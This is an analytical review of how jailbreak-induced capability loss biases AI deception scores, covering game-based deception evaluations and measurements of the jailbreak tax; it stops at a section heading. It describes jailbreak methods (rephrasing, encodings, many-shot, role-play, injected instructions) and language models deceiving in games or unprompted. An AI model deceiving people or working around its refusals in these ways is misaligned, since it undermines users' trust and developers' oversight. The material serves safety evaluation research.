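# Capability loss under jailbreaking as a bias in elicited deception scores

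## How deception skill is scored and why refusals get in the way

Deception evaluations test how well a language model can make others believe something false. The model's performance in a game or task is used to calculate a deception score. Developers and safety researchers want these scores because a model that misleads people well could hide its mistakes or get past the checks meant to catch them. Much of the work uses social deduction games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, in which a few players hold a secret hostile role and the rest try to identify them.

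Developers also train their models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way may refuse to lie, or may lie less well than it could, so the evaluator learns little about its skill at lying. Evaluators can try to get around this with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or other change meant to make a safety-trained model do what it would otherwise refuse. But a jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for the fraction of a model's normal performance that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak. If the tax also applies to lying, an evaluator who takes a low score at face value may underestimate how well the model can lie.

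### A game of Hoodwinked

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) introduced an early game of this kind for language models. The models that played it are long out of date, but the game is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The players are locked in a four-room house, and one player is secretly the killer. A separate copy of a language model plays each part. Each copy gets a prompt with the rules, its role, its location and the other players in the room, then picks an action from a numbered list, such as going to the kitchen or searching the closet. The killer can also choose to kill anyone in the same room. If a third player is present, that player's next prompt includes the killer's name. Innocent players win by finding a hidden key and escaping, or by voting the killer out.

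After each murder, every surviving player, including the killer, makes one statement. They then all vote simultaneously on whom to banish, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Killers usually deny everything or accuse someone else. In one transcript, a witness named the killer, and the killer replied that the witness was shifting the blame. The remaining player, who had seen nothing, sided with the killer, and the group banished the witness.

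O'Gara mainly measures how often the vote removes the killer, so a lower rate means a more successful killer. With GPT-3.5 as every player, the vote removed the killer in 32% of games without discussion and 43% with it. For the weaker GPT-3 Curie, discussion raised the rate from 33% to 55%. Discussion therefore helped the innocent players on balance, because those who had seen nothing could learn from witnesses.

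That makes the banishment rate a somewhat indirect measure of deception, so O'Gara looked for a more direct one in eyewitnesses' votes. An eyewitness already knows who the killer is, so discussion can only give the killer a chance to change the eyewitness's mind. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3 Curie voted correctly 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time after it. This 12-point drop is the closest the study comes to directly observing successful lies, though it was measured in one weak model. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly.

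O'Gara also compared killers and found that groups banished the more advanced model less often in 18 of 24 pairings. On average, they banished the more advanced killers in 36% of games and the less advanced in 51%. Both kinds of killer murdered about as many people, and witnesses saw a similar share of the murders (20% for the more advanced killers, 21% for the less advanced). The difference was in the votes of players who had seen nothing and had only the discussion to go on. O'Gara reasonably concludes that the more advanced models were more persuasive, although GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most measures.

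### What the number counts

*Hoodwinked* measures how often a model wins the vote and how often eyewitnesses change their minds, but it does not count false statements. Researchers use all three measures as deception scores, though a model can score high on one and low on another.

Win rate is the most common. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had models play a text version of that game, in which impostors must kill crewmates without being found out, and converted impostor wins into a rating they call Deception Elo, after the system used in chess. Every model starts at 1500. The formula first gives the impostor an expected chance of winning,

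E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400)),

where Ri is the impostor's rating and Rc is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game the impostor's rating moves by 32 × (S − E), with S equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated level with the crew has an expected chance of one half, so a win earns it 16 points. It earns the same 16 points whether it talked its way out of three accusations or nobody ever accused it.

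Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, compared impostor wins with a more direct measure of deception in a version of Among Us. Before and after every meeting, each player states how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. The deception measure is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of the impostor over the meeting. Across 20 models playing against one another, ratings based on impostor wins correlated at only 0.22 with this measure and at 0.47 with survival. An impostor can win by hiding until time runs out, without making anyone believe anything false. When copies of a single model filled all the seats, average suspicion of the impostor rose during meetings for all 21 models tested. This doesn't necessarily mean that the lies backfired, since honest players also present evidence in those meetings, but it does mean that many impostor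 wins owed little to persuasion.

Counting false statements misses deception that relies on true ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. A player who steers the talk towards true but irrelevant facts therefore deceives without lying. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 and used a second model to sort the deceptive remarks. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% of them and vague or noncommittal talk 91.2%, and neither predicted who won. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, instead treat everything a mafia player says as a lie by definition, which leaves no lying rate to measure.

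Kao and colleagues instead score how easily an outsider can identify the deceptive players. They gave transcripts of Mafia games to a detector model, which had to name the two mafia members. It found at least one of them in 52% of transcripts from games among GPT-4o players and in 59% of transcripts from human games, and from this they infer that the models deceive better than people do. The inference is shaky because blind guessing would also have done slightly worse on the model games (38% against 40%). The models also averaged 110 words a message while the humans averaged six, so the detector was reading two very different kinds of text.

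Any score based on fooling others also depends on who the others are. In *Hoodwinked*, groups of GPT-3 Ada players banished a GPT-3.5 killer in 14% of games, and groups of GPT-4 players banished the same killer in 46%. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, try to separate the liar from the company. They cut Mafia down to one exchange, in which a mafioso and a detective who knows the truth compete for the vote of an uninformed villager, and they model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

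logit(p) = v × (m − d).

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds that the mafioso wins, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If v = 1, a mafioso half a unit better than the detective wins about 62% of games, and the same mafioso wins about 38% against a detective one unit stronger than the first. If v = 0, the villager is guessing, and every mafioso wins half the time regardless of skill. When fitted to 14,000 games among ten models, the formula predicted held-out results fairly well, with its largest errors where the mafia side was heavily favoured. This makes m a better candidate for a skill score than a raw win rate, but it still describes only how the model played.

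### Can and will

How a model plays depends on both its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by their effect on task success. They argue that more of a capability never hurts, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. In one of their examples, a system with high communication skills is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. They warn that evaluations often conflate propensity with capability or with refusal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it.

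In most tests, the gap between what a model can do and what it does is small enough to ignore, because a model asked to solve an equation has not been trained to solve it badly. The gap can matter more in deception tasks because safety training targets the same behaviour that the evaluator wants to elicit at full strength, and it can suppress that behaviour without removing the skill.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows how much honesty alone can lower a deception score. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B play Among Us and steered only the two impostors' internal activations towards honesty. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one steering method and to 20% with another. Neither method had shown a measurable loss of capability, so the researchers attribute the fall to honesty rather than worse play, although the 5%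 win rate on its own would suggest that the impostors lacked skill.

Some tests deliberately measure propensity. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four models in a game with four rooms, one of which deducted points, and told only one model which room that was. The prompt didn't assign the informed model a deceptive role, but it still deceived the others in 73% of runs, on a broad definition that includes keeping quiet while another player chose the bad room. Three of the eight models tested did so in every run, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6%. That 6% measures how often GPT-5.6 Terra deceives without being told to. The game was not designed to measure how well it would lie if it tried.

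Milkowski and Weninger give another reason to expect a gap. They argue that safety training penalises plain falsehoods but largely doesn't penalise hedging or omission, so a trained model assigned a liar's role becomes vague. They studied only Llama 3.2, so this remains a conjecture, though it fits their counts. If they are right, a model can finish every game without refusing and still not show how well it can lie.

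### Getting a model to play

Elicitation is whatever an evaluator does (prompting, tools, further training) to get a model to show what it can do, whether or not the model has refused. Without help, impostors in Mirakhor's game would confess to their kills or fail to produce a usable alibi. Mirakhor had the game software suggest cover stories and reject self-incriminating remarks before anyone heard them. When the software checked remarks this way, the share of impostor remarks containing a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. Mirakhor calls the original failure strategic incompetence, which may be right, but a model trained to be honest might also confess, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

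A model can refuse openly or covertly. In a direct refusal, it explicitly declines the task. In evasive compliance, it appears to take part but does not do what the evaluator asked. For example, it may correct the false claim it was supposed to defend.

A role instruction is an ordinary game prompt that assigns a deceptive part, with nothing added to overcome refusal. O'Gara's killers read a description of their goal that ends "Tonight, deception is your friend." Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their models the rules of Among Us and no examples or personalities. *Lies We Can See* (2026), another Among Us study, states that the impostor role is part of the game's design and not a deception incentive that the researchers introduced. None of these prompts is a jailbreak, so many published deception scores carry no jailbreak tax. The scores can still be too low because the model held back.

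The distinction between a role instruction and a jailbreak is less clear outside games. In a talk on their work, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso said it was "surprisingly hard" to get models to deceive, and complained that many other evaluations force a persona on the model or make it lie under pressure. A persona prompt is a role instruction if it merely tells the model which part to play, but it is a jailbreak, however mild it looks, if the evaluator added it because the model would otherwise refuse.

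The natural baseline for measuring capability loss is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Nikolić and colleagues make the general point that without a baseline from an unaligned model, nobody can tell how much capability a jailbreak has removed. In a deception test, the baseline would stand in for willing-model skill, which is how well the model would deceive if it tried fully and had no jailbreak text in its prompt.

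Suppose an evaluator asks a model to play the killer and it declines. The evaluator adds a jailbreak, and the model agrees to play and wins 15 games out of 100. It may be a poor liar, in which case a helpful-only version would do no better. It may have been reluctant, accepting the part but then hinting at the truth or letting accusations stand. Or it may have tried its best but been distracted by the jailbreak text, so that it lost track of the rooms and gave an alibi that any witness could disprove. The score is 15% in each case, but only the first explanation is reassuring. In the other two cases, someone with a better prompt or the ability to train the model further might get it to lie much better. How much the jailbreak lowers the score probably also depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become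 more capable, although it measured this on biology questions, not deception.

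## The jailbreak tax: definition and first measurements

Researchers came across the jailbreak tax while trying to measure how well jailbreaks work. Many early papers reported success rates near 100%, but they usually counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the answers counted as successes were often useless. One paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

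They proposed a stricter score for each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a grading model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an enthusiastic answer with no content. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, this score was on average about 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while a simple search for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher.

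### Two early studies that disagreed

A low score on this scale can come from reluctance or from lost ability. Souly and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse. In one, they added jailbreaks to forbidden questions and gave them to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B trained not to refuse. In the other, they added jailbreaks to harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and gave them to a safety-trained model.

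Both experiments found a loss. In the first version of the study, almost all of the 27 jailbreaks lowered Dolphin's score. Dolphin scored close to zero when a jailbreak encoded the question in a way the model couldn't read, but it also did moderately worse when a jailbreak only asked for an unusual output format, which the model could clearly produce. On MMLU, GPT-4 answered 78% of questions correctly with no jailbreak, less than 50% with either of two translation jailbreaks, and 35% with an encoding jailbreak. These figures leave out responses that didn't pick a valid option, so open refusals can't explain the drop. Blind guessing would have scored about 25%. The drop from 78% to 35% is a loss of 55% of normal performance.

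In the revised version, which covered 37 jailbreaks, Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to do the most damage to Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's MMLU score. This correlation is less certain than the loss itself, because they counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which would count gibberish as a non-refusal. A jailbreak that turns answers into nonsense would therefore appear very effective at preventing refusals while greatly reducing ability, which could produce some of the correlation on its own.

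*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found much smaller losses with a single jailbreak. It tested agents, meaning models that use tools such as web search and email to carry out multi-step tasks. It used 110 harmful tasks, expanded to 440 with variants, each with a harmless counterpart. For example, the counterpart to ordering a fake passport is reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The tools were simulated, and the scoring relied mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order.

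The test for lost ability compares each agent's score on the harmful tasks it accepted under the jailbreak with its score on the harmless tasks. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks accepted under the jailbreak | Loss as a share of the harmless score | Harmful tasks refused under the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0% | 17% |
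| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.2% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.7% | 61.9% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.6% | 58.1% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.9% | 69.8% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.8% | 77.1% | −15% | 42% |

Ten of the fifteen models did worse on the jailbroken tasks than on the harmless ones, and five did better. Claude 3 Opus scored 15% higher, probably because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, not because the jailbreak made it better at using tools. The harmless tasks are rewrites of the harmful ones, and Opus refused 42% of the harmful ones, so those it accepted may have been easier than average. Scores on accepted tasks can be very unstable when a model accepts few of them. Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on the harmful tasks it accepted from the public test set and 37% on those it accepted from the private one.

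Two models in the study hardly ever refused, even without a jailbreak, so their scores with and without it cover almost the same harmful tasks and allow a cleaner comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 62.7% to 61.9% and Mistral Large 2's from 83.0% to 80.5%, relative losses of about 1% and 3%. These small losses support Andriushchenko and colleagues' conclusion that their jailbreak left the agents' abilities mostly intact, at least on tasks they describe as relatively easy. They also suggest that some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% loss in the table occurred because the harmful tasks are harder.

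Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed evasive compliance. GPT-4o sometimes started on a harmful task and then, for instance, wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. A low score on accepted tasks can therefore partly reflect reluctance.

### Making harmless questions forbidden

Neither study measured what happens when a jailbreak overcomes a real refusal on a question with a known answer. Dolphin already complied without a jailbreak, GPT-4 did not refuse MMLU questions, and the agents' harmful tasks differed from their harmless ones. Nikolić and colleagues wanted a model that refused, a jailbreak that got past the refusal, and a reliable measure of how well the same model answered before it was trained to refuse.

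The jailbreak tax is hard to measure with harmful questions, because judging whether a set of bomb instructions would work takes expertise that a grading model may lack. Nikolić and colleagues instead used questions that anyone can mark with an answer key: 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP test, 1,000 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH, which are labelled by difficulty. They used three methods to make models treat these questions as forbidden.

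The simplest way to make the models refuse was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. It told the model not to answer questions on the topic being tested, and the jailbreaks were not allowed to change it. With this prompt, LLaMA 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of GSM8K questions, while the 8B model refused only 69.5%.

In a second method, Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B and 70B models, training them further on thousands of questions paired with refusals. Both models then refused about 95% of GSM8K questions. This method is closer to how developers make models refuse harmful requests, though the refused topic is still artificial.

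The third method changed the questions instead of the model. GPT-4o rewrote GSM8K problems around topics such as bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the numbers and the logic. If the target model still answered, GPT-4o tried another topic, up to five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained to refuse harmful requests in general, refused 92.8% of the resulting dataset, EvilMath.

Rewriting a problem can make it harder even when the new topic is harmless, because the rewriter might garble the logic or the odd subject matter might confuse the model. To control for this, Nikolić and colleagues created UnicornMath by having GPT-4o rewrite the problems again around harmless but equally unexpected things, such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model could solve its UnicornMath version.

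Without a jailbreak, LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of those in UnicornMath, the control. Anyone who instead compared jailbroken EvilMath answers with ordinary GSM8K scores would have counted that whole gap as jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used UnicornMath accuracy as the baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the LLaMA models, they used the original model, before the instruction or fine-tuning.

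### The formula

The jailbreak tax depends on two quantities, and Nikolić and colleagues report a third alongside it:

success rate = P(the model does not refuse)

U = P(the answer is correct | the model does not refuse)

B = P(the baseline model's answer is correct)

jailbreak tax = (B − U) / B

P is the probability over the test questions, and the vertical bar means "given that". U is the jailbroken utility, meaning how often the model is right when it answers under the jailbreak. B is the baseline utility.

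LLaMA 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of GSM8K problems right. If a jailbreak has a tax of 91%, U is 93.9% × (1 − 0.91), so about 8.5% of the jailbroken answers would be right.

U counts only the questions that the model answers, because otherwise a weak jailbreak would look like a damaging one. Many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, got LLaMA 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions. The model's baseline accuracy on that test was 79.2%. If the jailbreak produced 200 answers to 1,000 questions and 156 were right, U would be 78% and the tax about 1.5%. Marking the 800 refusals as wrong would lower accuracy to 15.6% and raise the apparent loss to about 80%, almost all of it due to refusals.

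Nikolić and colleagues' formula counts any non-refusal as a successful jailbreak, but at one point they describe a jailbreak as successful when the answer is correct and in the required format. The formula makes more sense, because under that description every successful answer would be correct by definition and U would always be 100%.

The formula can misstate the tax when refusals are common, because B is an average over all the questions but U is an average over only those the model answered. If a jailbreak works mostly on easy questions, U will be too high and the tax too low. This could have happened in their data, since most of the jailbreaks worked on fewer than half of the GSM8K questions when a system prompt forbade maths. An evaluator could avoid the problem by calculating B on only the questions the jailbroken model answered.

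Multiple-choice tests also limit how large the tax can get. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so on WMDP the tax for LLaMA 3.1 70B cannot go much above (79.2 − 25) / 79.2, or 68%, unless the model does worse than guessing. On GSM8K the model has to produce a number, so the tax can approach 100%. A 60% tax would therefore leave the model close to guessing on WMDP but still solving more than a third of the problems on GSM8K.

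### Results by type of jailbreak

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found that the tax ranged from almost none of the model's accuracy to almost all of it. When the system prompt forbade the topic, the smallest tax came from adding an instruction to that prompt telling the model to answer after all, which caused no loss on WMDP or GSM8K. Many-shot prompting also largely preserved accuracy on both tests, as did counter-fine-tuning, which trains the model on ordinary questions and answers until it stops refusing.

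Automated rephrasing attacks reduced accuracy the most. In these attacks, a second model keeps rewriting the request, often adding a fictional scenario or an emotional appeal, until the target answers. One such attack removed 91% of LLaMA 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K under the system prompt. The largest loss in any of the experiments was 92% according to the published paper, though an earlier workshop abstract gave 97%. On the hardest level of MATH, a translation jailbreak and another rephrasing attack each removed more than 40% of the model's accuracy.

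Part of the loss from rephrasing might come from altered questions. If the rewriting model drops a number or changes a condition, the target can reason correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the key, which the evaluator would record as lost ability. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues ran a second version of the attack with the largest loss, telling the rewriter to change only the context around the question. They gave the other rephrasing attack a similar instruction from the start. That other attack still caused some of the largest losses, so altered questions are probably not the whole explanation, although the rewriter may not always have followed the instruction.

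Some of the errors are clearly mistakes in reasoning. In one EvilMath problem, a smuggler receives several pay rises, and the question is how much more the smuggler earns over 20 shipments than a second worker on a starting salary. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms on the harmless version, which has the same numbers. Under many-shot prompting, it wrote out a detailed solution to the harmful version but needlessly split the shipments between different rates of pay and arrived at 7. A type of jailbreak with a low average tax can therefore still cause errors on individual problems.

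The tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku was smaller, at up to 26% on EvilMath. Two rephrasing attacks got answers from it more than 99% of the time, so there were few refusals to distort the figure. This test is the most realistic because the jailbreaks had to overcome a commercial model's safety training. But the models faced different problems, and the researchers had filtered Claude's to ones it could solve when they were worded differently, so the result doesn't show that Claude withstands jailbreaks better than LLaMA.

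### What did not predict the tax

Nikolić and colleagues examined whether an evaluator could estimate the tax from any of three things that are easier to observe, but none of them worked.

A jailbreak's success rate did not clearly predict its tax. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. On WMDP, for example, counter-fine-tuning and the most damaging rephrasing attack succeeded about equally often, but only the rephrasing attack reduced capability much. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals also reduced capability the most. LLaMA 3.1 405B showed a slight trend of that kind on WMDP, but the experiments as a whole did not. They covered only eight jailbreaks, some in several variants, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, they show that an evaluator can infer little about the quality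 of the answers from a high success rate.

For most jailbreaks, the tax also stayed about the same across the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of LLaMA 3.1. It should have been lower in the larger models if jailbreaks did damage mainly because unusual prompts easily confuse small models. These models cover a fairly narrow range of ability, though. The 70B and 405B versions scored 93.9% and 95.1% on GSM8K, too close for that test to show much effect of ability on the tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* later tested newer Claude models and found a smaller tax in the more capable ones.

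The last candidate was task difficulty. LLaMA 3.1 70B normally solves 90.1% of level 1 problems in MATH, 77.1% at level 3 and 44.5% at level 5. The rephrasing attack with the highest tax removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy at level 5, but it removed even more on the much easier GSM8K. Because the tax is a fraction of the baseline, similar taxes can correspond to very different drops in score. An 80% tax at level 5 lowers accuracy from 44.5% to 8.9%, a drop of about 36 points, while a 91% tax on GSM8K is a drop of about 85 points. To correct a raw score, an evaluator needs to know whether the percentage loss or the loss in points stays constant across tasks, which these results don't establish.

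### Where the loss comes from

A jailbroken model might do badly because its safety training had already made it less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. If this effect explained the results, no jailbreak could restore the original score, because the model would no longer have the ability.

Some jailbreaks have almost no tax. A model forbidden to do maths scores as well as the original once a simple counter-instruction removes the ban, so the ban must have left its ability intact. A rephrasing attack on the same model leaves it with less than a tenth of the accuracy. That loss must come from what the attack puts in the prompt, whether distracting text, a changed question or something else.

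This argument is strongest for the system-prompt experiments, which left the model itself unchanged. It is somewhat weaker for the fine-tuned models. Counter-fine-tuning restored their scores, but it trained them on correct answers, which could in principle have retaught a skill that the first round of training had damaged. Nikolić and colleagues checked for general damage by testing the 8B model on topics it was still allowed to discuss. The version fine-tuned to refuse maths scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% for the original. The version fine-tuned to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy MATH problems, compared with 88.5%. So the training did no broad harm, though these checks can't rule out harm to the forbidden subject itself.

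For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the comparison between EvilMath and UnicornMath uses the same safety-trained model for both, so any general loss of capability from its safety training cancels out. The remaining difference could come from the jailbreak text or from the harmful subject matter, since a model that agrees to work on a problem about bombs may still handle it differently from one about unicorns. An experimenter could separate the two by adding the same jailbreaks to the UnicornMath problems, where there is nothing to refuse. A deception test could likewise include a harmless control task.

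## How the loss varies with the model, the task and the prompt

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic added 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology tests. The average loss was 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The loss also tended to be larger on tasks that need more reasoning and under jailbreaks that add more text.

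### The tests and the scoring

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, injected instructions (text made to look like a legitimate order or part of the conversation) and character strings optimised by an algorithm. Each jailbreak applies a fixed template or encoding, and no second model rewrites the question.

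All five tests are multiple-choice. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, VCT Text covers virology, and CloningScenarios contains multi-step problems about copying DNA. Zhu and colleagues use them as harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology questions and assume the losses would be similar.

For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking. One asked for the answer directly, others requested step-by-step reasoning, and another told the model to decode the text first. They kept only the highest of the ten scores and calculated

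loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak) / (best accuracy without it).

This rule exists because a determined attacker would also look for the wording that works best. No single prompt was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations, and using any one prompt throughout would have lowered most of the jailbroken scores by several points. An evaluator who tries only one prompt will therefore tend to measure a larger loss than the one reported here. The highest of ten scores is partly luck, but the baseline is also the highest of ten, so some of that luck cancels out.

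This formula would count a refusal as lost capability, unlike Nikolić and colleagues' formula. A model might, for instance, decline a harmless question because it recognised the jailbreak text as an attack.

### Stronger models lost less

The table shows the average loss across the jailbreaks, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. The tests that need the least reasoning are on the left.

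| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

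These percentages probably understate the difference between weak and strong models, because a model could get about 25% by guessing on a test such as GPQA Diamond. Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and 39.1% with one, so it lost 64% of the accuracy it had above guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, so it lost 8% of its accuracy above guessing.

Most of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss at maximum effort comes from CloningScenarios, since its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. Extra thinking raised its baseline on CloningScenarios from 75.8% to 97.0% but raised its average jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%. Scores on this test move in steps of about three points, which fits a test of 33 questions. With so few questions, a score of 75.8% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of ten such scores will often be too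 high. Some of the 25% loss on CloningScenarios may therefore come from a lucky baseline, though luck alone probably wouldn't raise the baseline by 21 points.

A jailbroken model typically scored about as well as an unjailbroken model one or two steps weaker. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every test. Someone comparing their scores would correctly conclude that Opus is stronger but would underestimate by how much.

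### Encoded and unencoded jailbreaks

The averages combine two patterns. The loss from role-play and injected instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and was generally below 10% from Sonnet 4 on, with exceptions such as an injected-instruction jailbreak that caused a 10–14% loss in two of the later models. The strongest automated attack caused almost no loss.

The loss from encodings fell more gradually. Strong models handled the simple encodings with almost no loss, but some of the complex ones still reduced their accuracy by about a third, and a handful remained difficult for every model. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model decoded the question and how well it answered. Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of Haiku's loss therefore came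 from failing to decode the question.

Most jailbreaks reduce the stronger models' capability only slightly and a few reduce it a great deal, so the average loss describes neither group well. An evaluator testing deception would also be more likely to use role-play or an added instruction than an elaborate encoding. For correcting another score, the loss measured with the same jailbreak on the same model is a much better guide than the average of 28 jailbreaks.

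### Reasoning in an encoding

According to Zhu and colleagues, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) showed that models struggle when they have to write out their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A translation test would therefore miss this problem. In most of the biology tests, a model could avoid this problem by decoding the question and then reasoning in ordinary English.

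One plausible cause is that models see very little reasoning in ciphers during training. Studies of human languages suggest the same. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open models maths and science questions in eleven languages. The models often reasoned in English or Chinese even when told to use another language, so the researchers began the models' reasoning with a short phrase in the requested language.

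With this phrase, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoned in the requested language on 98% of competition maths problems, up from 46%, but its accuracy fell by a third, from 25.5% to 17.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version lost about half its accuracy, falling from 17.4% to 8.3%. On much easier school maths, the larger model lost no accuracy and the smaller one lost about 3%. As with the Claude models, the stronger model lost less, and the loss was greater on problems that needed more reasoning.

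The script matters as well. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested distilled R1 models on logic puzzles and found that making them reason in Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44–115% compared with their usual reasoning. For Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the models had to reason in the script of the question. Ciphers may cause a larger loss, because training data contains far more Hindi than any invented cipher. But neither study tested ciphers, and changing language can alter more than how familiar the text is.

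### Tasks that need more reasoning

Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test needs by comparing a model's baseline accuracy when it answered directly with its baseline accuracy under the best prompt that let it reason first. They call the difference the reasoning gap. Averaged over the models, it was 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT Text, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

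Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The two tests with the largest reasoning gaps had the largest losses, but the order didn't match exactly, since CloningScenarios had the largest average loss at about 25%. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between reasoning gap and loss was 0.90, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

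With only five tests, even a correlation of 0.90 is fairly weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 and call the pattern suggestive, but an exact two-sided p-value would be 0.08, because ten of the 120 possible orderings of five tests give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The correlation was only 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which lost about a third of its accuracy on nearly every test, probably because it failed at the decoding stage. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, the losses in the table give a correlation of 0.60. The tests also differ in subject and question length, either of which could affect the loss.

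Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors build up from step to step. A recall question has few steps in which an error could spread. They didn't test this explanation.

A task can be hard without requiring much reasoning. The virology questions in VCT Text are hard, with a baseline of only 47.9% for Haiku 4.5, but reasoning first helps relatively little because a model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't. The distinction between difficulty and reasoning may explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no larger jailbreak tax on harder maths. Their maths problems varied in difficulty but all required reasoning, whereas the Claude study mainly compares reasoning with recall.

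### Longer jailbreaks

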